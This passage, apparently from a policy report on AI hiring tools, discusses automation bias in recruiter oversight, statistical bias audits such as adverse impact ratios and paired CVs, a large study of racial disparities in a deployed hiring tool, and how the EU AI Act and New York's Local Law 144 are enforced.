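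Warnings and general training seem to be weak safeguards. The professionals in Italy and Germany were explicitly warned about discrimination and followed the AI anyway, and hiring experience did not protect Wilson's participants. Training on the particular tool seems more promising, especially if recruiters practise on cases with known errors and learn which ones they missed. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises the Joint Research Centre's study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. Few recruiters get this data now, because they rarely learn how a rejected applicant would have performed.

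Override rates are cheap to measure but easy to misread. Suppose the ranking tool is wrong about 40 of the 400 applicants, and the recruiter is as good at judging advice as the people in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* were without explanations. The recruiter would override 40% of the wrong scores and about 30% of the right ones:

| | Tool wrong (40) | Tool right (360) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter overrides | 16 | 108 | 124 |
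| Recruiter accepts | 24 | 252 | 276 |

Only 16 of the 124 overrides would correct a mistake, and the final list would contain 132 errors instead of 40, even though the override rate of 31% looks like diligent oversight. A real recruiter might do better, particularly with a tool that is usually right. Still, the example shows why an employer needs to know which overrides were correct.

In hiring, the right answer is often disputed. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that overseers who protect candidates' rights have to consider EU discrimination law and need not accept the provider's statistical definition of fairness. Without an agreed right answer, it is hard to say that the AI unduly influenced an overseer. The best available check is probably still a blind second assessment of a sample that includes both overridden and accepted cases. The employer should also compare overrides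 by group, since a recruiter who reverses the AI's rejections mostly for men is adding a bias of their own.

### The case for keeping people involved

Given these results, human oversight may make automated hiring look acceptable without preventing harm. In a policy brief on the draft AI Act, Walter (2023) argued that people are not always reliable monitors of AI, and that the law should use human oversight only where it has proved effective at preventing harm.

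Wilson and colleagues nevertheless want to keep people in the process, because people are flexible, accountable and capable of moral judgement. *Human oversight as means to achieve fairness in the European AI Act governance* similarly treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness, along with the absence of discrimination. An applicant can explain to a recruiter that an employment gap was parental leave, and the recruiter can decide not to count it. This discretion has some value even if the recruiter would never notice a bias across 400 applications.

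Removing the recruiter would also leave the biased tool in place. In the American experiment, people slightly reduced the effect of severe bias, and in Denmark they did more to reduce the gap between women and men. People can also make outcomes worse, as managers did when they overrode the job test, but there was evidence that the test could predict how long people would stay, and many hiring tools have no such evidence.

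The experiments also tested only one kind of oversight, the review of individual candidates. Article 14 requires that people can also monitor the system as a whole and stop it. None of these studies gave an HR analyst the results for hundreds of women and men and asked whether the tool should stay in use. People may do better at that task, because they would not have to spot bias in single CVs.

Walter's condition is too strict as a rule for involving people at all, because without them the tool would reject applicants on its own, which the GDPR largely prohibits. But it is a reasonable condition for counting them as a safeguard. An employer that has never tested whether its recruiters catch the tool's mistakes should assume that most of those mistakes will reach the shortlist, and insist on a tool that makes fewer of them.

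## Discrimination audits and official inspection

An employer that wants a tool with fewer mistakes must first measure the mistakes its current tool makes. An outsider can do part of this without understanding the model, by comparing its results for different groups or by sending it test applications. In the largest study of a deployed hiring tool, researchers compared results by group and found racial disparities that did not show up in the pooled figures. The AI Act gives authorities wide powers to look for similar problems, but it does not require an independent audit of hiring tools, and many countries have been slow to decide who will inspect them.

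### Comparing selection rates

The simplest audit needs only two facts about each applicant: which group they belong to and whether they made the shortlist. The adverse impact ratio compares a group's selection rate with that of the group selected most often:

$$\text{adverse impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{highest selection rate of any group}}$$

In the running example, 38 of the 400 applicants scored 70 or more. Suppose half of the applicants were women, and 14 women and 24 men reached the cutoff. The selection rates are then 7% for women and 12% for men, a ratio of 0.58. Under the four-fifths rule, US agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look more closely.

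A low ratio can easily arise by chance when few people get through, so auditors also test for statistical significance. A common test divides the difference between the selection rates, *s*₁ and *s*₂, by the variation one would expect if both groups had the same chance:

$$z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and *p̂* is the selection rate for all applicants combined. By convention, a *z* of at least 1.96 is significant. The employer's figures give 1.7, so a gap this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The employer cannot conclude from this either that the tool disadvantages women or that it is fair.

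The result is clearer if more people pass. Suppose the same tool screens applicants for two other vacancies:

| | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First vacancy | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 for women |
| Second vacancy | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 for men |
| Pooled | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.0 |

Both disparities are statistically significant, with a *z* of 2.8, but they disappear when the auditor pools the vacancies. The disadvantage to men in the second job does not help a woman who applied for the first.

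Pooling vacancies can also show a disparity that is absent within each one. For example, one vacancy might have a selection rate of 10% for both women and men, and another a rate of 50% for both. If 150 women and 50 men apply for the first, and 50 women and 150 men for the second, the pooled selection rates are 20% for women and 40% for men. The ratio is 0.5, although women and men were selected at the same rate within each vacancy.

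The ratio also looks better when most people pass. If a tool passes 90% of women and 98% of men, the ratio is 0.92, which looks acceptable, but women are five times as likely as men to fail. An auditor should therefore report the pass rates as well as the ratio.

Selection rates do not show why a disparity exists. The model may have copied past discrimination, or fewer women in the applicant pool may have had a certificate that the job really requires. Equal rates do not show that the tool picks suitable applicants, since a lottery would also produce equal rates on average. The rates also leave out people who never applied because an advertising system did not show them the vacancy.

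### No fixed threshold in Europe

EU equality law has no four-fifths rule. Under its directives, an apparently neutral criterion or practice is indirect discrimination if it puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can show that it was an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

Courts decide case by case how large a disadvantage has to be. In *Seymour-Smith* (C-167/97), the Court of Justice considered a British rule that only people with two years in a job could claim unfair dismissal. About 77% of men and 69% of women met the condition, a ratio of 0.89. The court thought this gap did not appear large enough, but added that a smaller disparity could suffice if it persisted over a long period. An employer with a ratio of 0.85 in every vacancy for five years would therefore be unwise to rely on the American threshold.

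The ratio of 0.67 in the first vacancy above would probably be enough to require the employer to justify its tool. The employer would then have to explain why it was necessary to rank people by their resemblance to past invitees, which is difficult without evidence that people who resemble them do the job better. American law also has a justification stage, so a ratio below 0.8 can start an investigation there but does not prove that the employer broke the law.

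The applicant who scored 62 still has to find a way to get the figures. In *Meister* (C-415/10), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right under the equality directives to learn whether the employer had hired someone else. However, a court may count the employer's complete refusal to disclose information as one of the facts that suggest discrimination.

### What researchers found in a deployed tool

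Most vendors do not let outsiders analyse real decisions, but pymetrics did, and it had no power to edit or veto the results. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford University, analysed about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The data ran from December 2018 to December 2022.

Applicants to these employers played online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model then either recommended an applicant or did not. Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection because positions attracted about 2,400 applications on average and employers could hardly review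 them all.

Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled all the applications and found no disparity large enough to prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues also found none in the pooled data, but they did find such disparities when they tested each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Pooled ratio | Positions with adverse impact on the group |
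|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |

Black applicants sent 25.9% of their applications to positions with adverse impact, and Asian applicants sent 14.7% of theirs. If the models had recommended applicants from these groups at the same rate as those from the most favoured group in each of those positions, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have passed.

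These figures include a correction for the number of tests, because some positions will fail by chance when researchers test hundreds of them. Without the correction, 17.6% of positions had adverse impact on Black applicants. Only about 40% of applicants had reported their race, and the researchers left out positions with fewer than 30 of these applicants, so they think their results understate the problem.

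Pooling the figures hid the disparities, much as in the example with two vacancies. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. In the real data, even grouping positions by occupation hid almost all of the disparities.

The company also tried to remove bias from every model before using it, but a model that passes on the test data can still fail with the people who apply for a particular job. This matters under the AI Act because the provider tests its tool before sale and assesses its own compliance. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's (2026) request for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*.

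### Rejected everywhere

Bommasani and colleagues also followed people who applied to several positions. On average, pymetrics did not recommend 41.8% of applications. If decisions at that rate were independent, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would fail all four, but 10% did. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% failed all ten, also more than the researchers expected from independent decisions.

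One reason is that the company stored applicants' game results and reused them for 330 days, so similar models repeatedly scored the same performance. In 42 cases, different employers shared a model, so an applicant rejected by one was certain to be rejected by the other.

Applying to more positions would have reduced applicants' risk of being rejected everywhere. The researchers had pymetrics run 495 of its models on a sample of 939 applicants, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But people would have needed to apply to 25 plausible positions to bring that risk below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

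It is less certain that the shared vendor caused the excess. Some applicants may have been weaker candidates whom competent employers would have rejected even without a shared vendor. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure applicants' quality. They compared their data with an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, and found that rejections in that experiment were no more correlated than chance would predict. But those applications were designed to be about equally attractive, so they lacked the differences in quality that would make employers agree. The comparison would be more convincing with real applicants whom several unrelated vendors had assessed.

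Repeated rejection of the same person by several employers is also hard to challenge legally if it does not correlate with sex, ethnicity or another protected characteristic. An audit of one employer would not reveal the pattern, because that employer sees only its own decision. Detecting it requires linking the person's results across employers, which normally only the vendor can do.

### Sending pairs of CVs

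An auditor without data on real applicants can submit pairs of CVs that differ only in a detail such as the name, as Karvonen and Marks did with language models. Researchers tested human recruiters this way long before they tested software. Bommasani and colleagues report that, in the experiment by Kline and colleagues, employers discriminated against applicants with distinctively Black names for about 7% of positions.

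The method's strength is that it isolates a cause. If two CVs differ only in the name, "Anna" or "Jonas", and only Jonas's passes, the name made the difference, provided the auditor has run each CV several times to rule out random variation.

However, the test covers only the details that the auditor changes. The ranking tool takes nine points off for a long employment gap. If the auditor gives two CVs the same gap and different names, they will get the same score, and the tool will look fair. A comparison of selection rates will still reveal a disparity if more women than men have such gaps. An auditor needs both tests, because comparing selection rates can also miss discrimination when better qualifications among the women who apply offset a penalty for women's names.

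Names are also imperfect signals, because they can suggest age and social class along with ethnicity. Small tests can miss rare effects. If a tool changed its decision in 3% of pairs, an auditor who tried 50 pairs would see no change about one time in five. Paired CVs are of little use for tools that assess games or recorded interviews, because it is much harder to produce two performances that differ in only one respect.

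Sending fictitious applications to an employer tests the whole hiring process, so the results do not show whether the software or a recruiter caused a rejection. This method also wastes recruiters' time and involves deception, which some researchers object to. An auditor who can submit CVs directly to the tool avoids these problems but learns nothing about what recruiters do with the scores.

### What an auditor needs

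| Question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Do women and men pass at different rates in this vacancy? | Every applicant's outcome and sex |
| Does the tool react to a name or an employment gap? | Permission to submit test CVs |
| Did the tool produce this applicant's score of 62? | The original input, the log and the same version of the model |
| Did the recruiter or the tool cause the disparity? | The scores and the recruiter's decisions, kept separately |
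| Could a fairer model predict as well? | The training data and the ability to train alternatives |
| Does a high score predict good work? | The later performance of people the employer hired |

None of the first four rows requires anyone to understand the model.

The first row is often harder than it looks. Sex and age are ordinary personal data under the GDPR, so an employer with a good reason can use them in a test with few special restrictions. Ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation belong to special categories, which the GDPR forbids organisations to process unless an exception applies.

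Article 4a of the AI Act, which the European Parliament and Council added in 2026, provides such an exception for detecting and correcting bias. It extends an earlier exception, which covered only providers of high-risk systems, to employers that use those systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. An employer can therefore do its own bias testing on a tool, even if the provider has claimed an exemption for it. The article is in a part of the Act that already applies, so the employer need not wait until December 2027.

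The employer must meet the same strict conditions as a provider. Besides the limits on necessity and retention, these include pseudonymising the sensitive data, restricting and documenting access, and recording why the processing was necessary. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities had urged legislators to keep the exception strictly necessary and clearly limited. Orrick also notes that the extension creates no obligation to look for bias.

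The condition that other parties must not receive or access the sensitive data may hinder independent audits, because the Act does not specify whether an outside auditor working on the employer's behalf counts as another party. A cautious auditor could write the test and have the employer run it on its own systems and share only the totals. The auditor would then have to trust that the employer used the right data. A similar problem arises if the provider holds the scores and the employer holds the data on ethnicity.

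Employers may also lack the data they are permitted to process. Employers in much of Europe do not ask applicants about their ethnicity, and applicants may reasonably refuse to tell a company that is deciding whether to hire them. If the people who answer differ from those who don't, the selection rates will be misleading. It would help to collect the answers separately from the application and tell applicants that recruiters cannot see them.

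### Who may inspect a hiring tool

Market surveillance authorities are the main inspectors under the AI Act. EU countries already have such bodies to check that products like toys and machines meet safety rules. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, these authorities can obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, monitor systems remotely, order corrections and impose penalties. Anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to them.

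If the applicant who scored 62 did so in 2028, the authority could obtain the software firm's technical file and the employer's logs, check whether the tool had passed its tests for women, and compare the results with what happened in the vacancy. It would not usually start with the source code, because Article 74 allows access to the code only if the authority needs it to assess compliance and has found other tests and documents insufficient.

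This restriction matters less than it seems for a neural network, because the code mainly shows how the firm trained and runs the model. The model's behaviour depends on millions of numbers learned from data, so an inspector would usually learn more by rerunning job applications through it. A scorecard's code might contain the whole list of points, but the technical file should then contain it too.

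Under Article 77, equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain information and documents kept under the Act when they need them for their work. The 2026 amendment routes these requests through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay and, if necessary, get the material from the provider or employer. Equality bodies can still ask companies directly where other laws give them that power. If the documents are not enough to establish whether someone has discriminated, an equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the tool.

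The Commission's AI Office, rather than a national authority, supervises a system built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group developed both. If an AI company sold a CV-ranking product built on its own model, the AI Office could enter its premises, question its staff and order it to preserve data. An independent employer that used the product would still answer to the national authority, as would a software firm that built a tool on another company's model.

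### Which authorities are in place

Countries were supposed to appoint their authorities by 2 August 2025. In March 2026, the Commission's list contained only eight of the 27 national contact points, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). By 17 June, nine countries had appointed both types of authority the Act requires, 12 had partly done so or published plans, and six had appointed none, according to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that runs an online guide to the Act. All 27 had named their authorities for fundamental rights.

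Germany now has an inspector too. On 29 July, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), which regulates networks such as telecoms and energy, announced that it had become a market surveillance authority and the central point for complaints. Its remit includes certain AI systems for managing workers.

| Country | Market surveillance for AI |
|---|---|
| Germany | Bundesnetzagentur and sector authorities, since July 2026 |
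| Ireland | 15 existing bodies |
| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency, since October 2025 |
| Finland | Several existing authorities, since January 2026 |
| France | Proposed law only, as of June 2026 |
| Netherlands | Draft law with ten sector authorities, as of April 2026 |
| Austria and Belgium | No appointment as of June 2026 |

It can be hard to establish which authorities enforce the Act in a given country, as reports on Denmark show. The Future of Life Institute reports that a Danish law named three authorities from August 2025. But *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), an article in the newspaper B.T., reported in August 2026 that Denmark had not appointed a national supervisor. Both could be right if the earlier law covered only part of the Act. In *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, Cabas Arráiz (2026) counted 41 market surveillance authorities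 in 30 European countries by September, including some missing from the Commission's own lists.

The delay has done limited harm to applicants so far, because the high-risk duties for employment have not started. But an equality body that must go through a market surveillance authority cannot do so until its country has one. New authorities also need time to hire people who can test a model.

Many of the chosen authorities know more about networks or cybersecurity than about hiring. Ireland's list, however, includes the Workplace Relations Commission (Technology's Legal Edge, *Ready, Set, Regulate*, 2025), which already handles employment disputes, including discrimination claims. Elsewhere, the quality of inspections may depend on how well the technical authority works with the equality body, as the amended Article 77 now requires it to do.

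### Fines and the missing impact assessment

An employer or provider that breaches its duties for high-risk AI systems can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For banned practices, such as emotion recognition at work, the maximum is €35 million or 7%. Giving an authority incorrect or misleading information can cost up to €7.5 million or 1%.

The maximum fine for small and medium-sized firms is the lower of the two amounts. A software firm with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €300,000 for breaching its high-risk duties, while an employer with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. The 2026 amendment gave small mid-caps the same lower limit for most breaches. It also allowed fines for suppliers that breach their duty to agree in writing what help they will give the maker of a high-risk tool, which could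 help a software firm that depends on a rented language model. Applicants do not receive the fines and would have to claim compensation separately.

Assessing the tool's effects before using it could prevent some of these breaches. Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment, in which the deployer identifies who could be affected, what could go wrong and what it would do about it. The deployer must send the results to the market surveillance authority. But this duty covers only public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and users of certain credit and insurance tools. A city council that ranked job applicants would have to do the assessment, but most private employers would not, even if they used the same tool on more applicants.

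Private employers will often need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR instead, because they systematically evaluate people to make important decisions about them. That assessment should also consider discrimination. The employer normally keeps it in its own files, so an authority may learn of a problem only after someone complains.

### New York's experiment with mandatory audits

Unlike the EU, New York City requires bias audits of certain automated tools used for hiring or promotion. Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using these tools without a bias audit and the required notices, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*. An independent auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the employer publishes a summary. The department began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

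*Null Compliance* (2024) examined what applicants could see. Student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them (under 5%) and notices about the tools from 13. A missing report does not prove a violation, because some employers may not have used a tool that the law covers. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a person's judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. Outsiders therefore cannot distinguish an employer that has no such tool from one that has wrongly decided the law does not apply. The researchers call this null compliance.

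In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, while the city department that enforces the law had found one, as *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI, according to the comptroller's newsletter, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department handled complaints inconsistently and did little proactive enforcement. It has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

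The audits may also miss discrimination. Bommasani and colleagues point out that official guidance lets a vendor give an auditor data from several employers, and that the city's worked example seems to merge that data. An employer could then publish a reassuring ratio despite a disparity in its own vacancies. The law covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so an audit might not reveal that a tool rejects older or disabled applicants.

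Employers in New York can decide that the law does not cover them. The EU has avoided part of this problem, because an employer cannot escape the high-risk duties by saying that a recruiter makes the decision. Employers will also have to tell every applicant about the tool, which should lead to better-informed complaints. But a provider can still wrongly decide that its tool is exempt.

Inspectors could also struggle to find the users of a high-risk tool. Providers must register such tools in an EU database, but private employers do not have to register their use. An authority that discovered a flaw in the ranking tool would need the software firm's customer list to find the affected applicants. It should ask for that list routinely, then check a random sample of customers without waiting for complaints. The comptroller found 17 possible breaches by checking companies in this way.

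For each vacancy with enough applicants, the authority should request the selection rates of women and men, and of other groups where the data exist. It can combine vacancies with fewer applicants if they use the same model and similar criteria, as long as the separate figures remain available. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend that legislators consider giving independent researchers access to hiring data, as the EU already does for very large online platforms. They worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data voluntarily, and the AI Act gives researchers no right to demand it.
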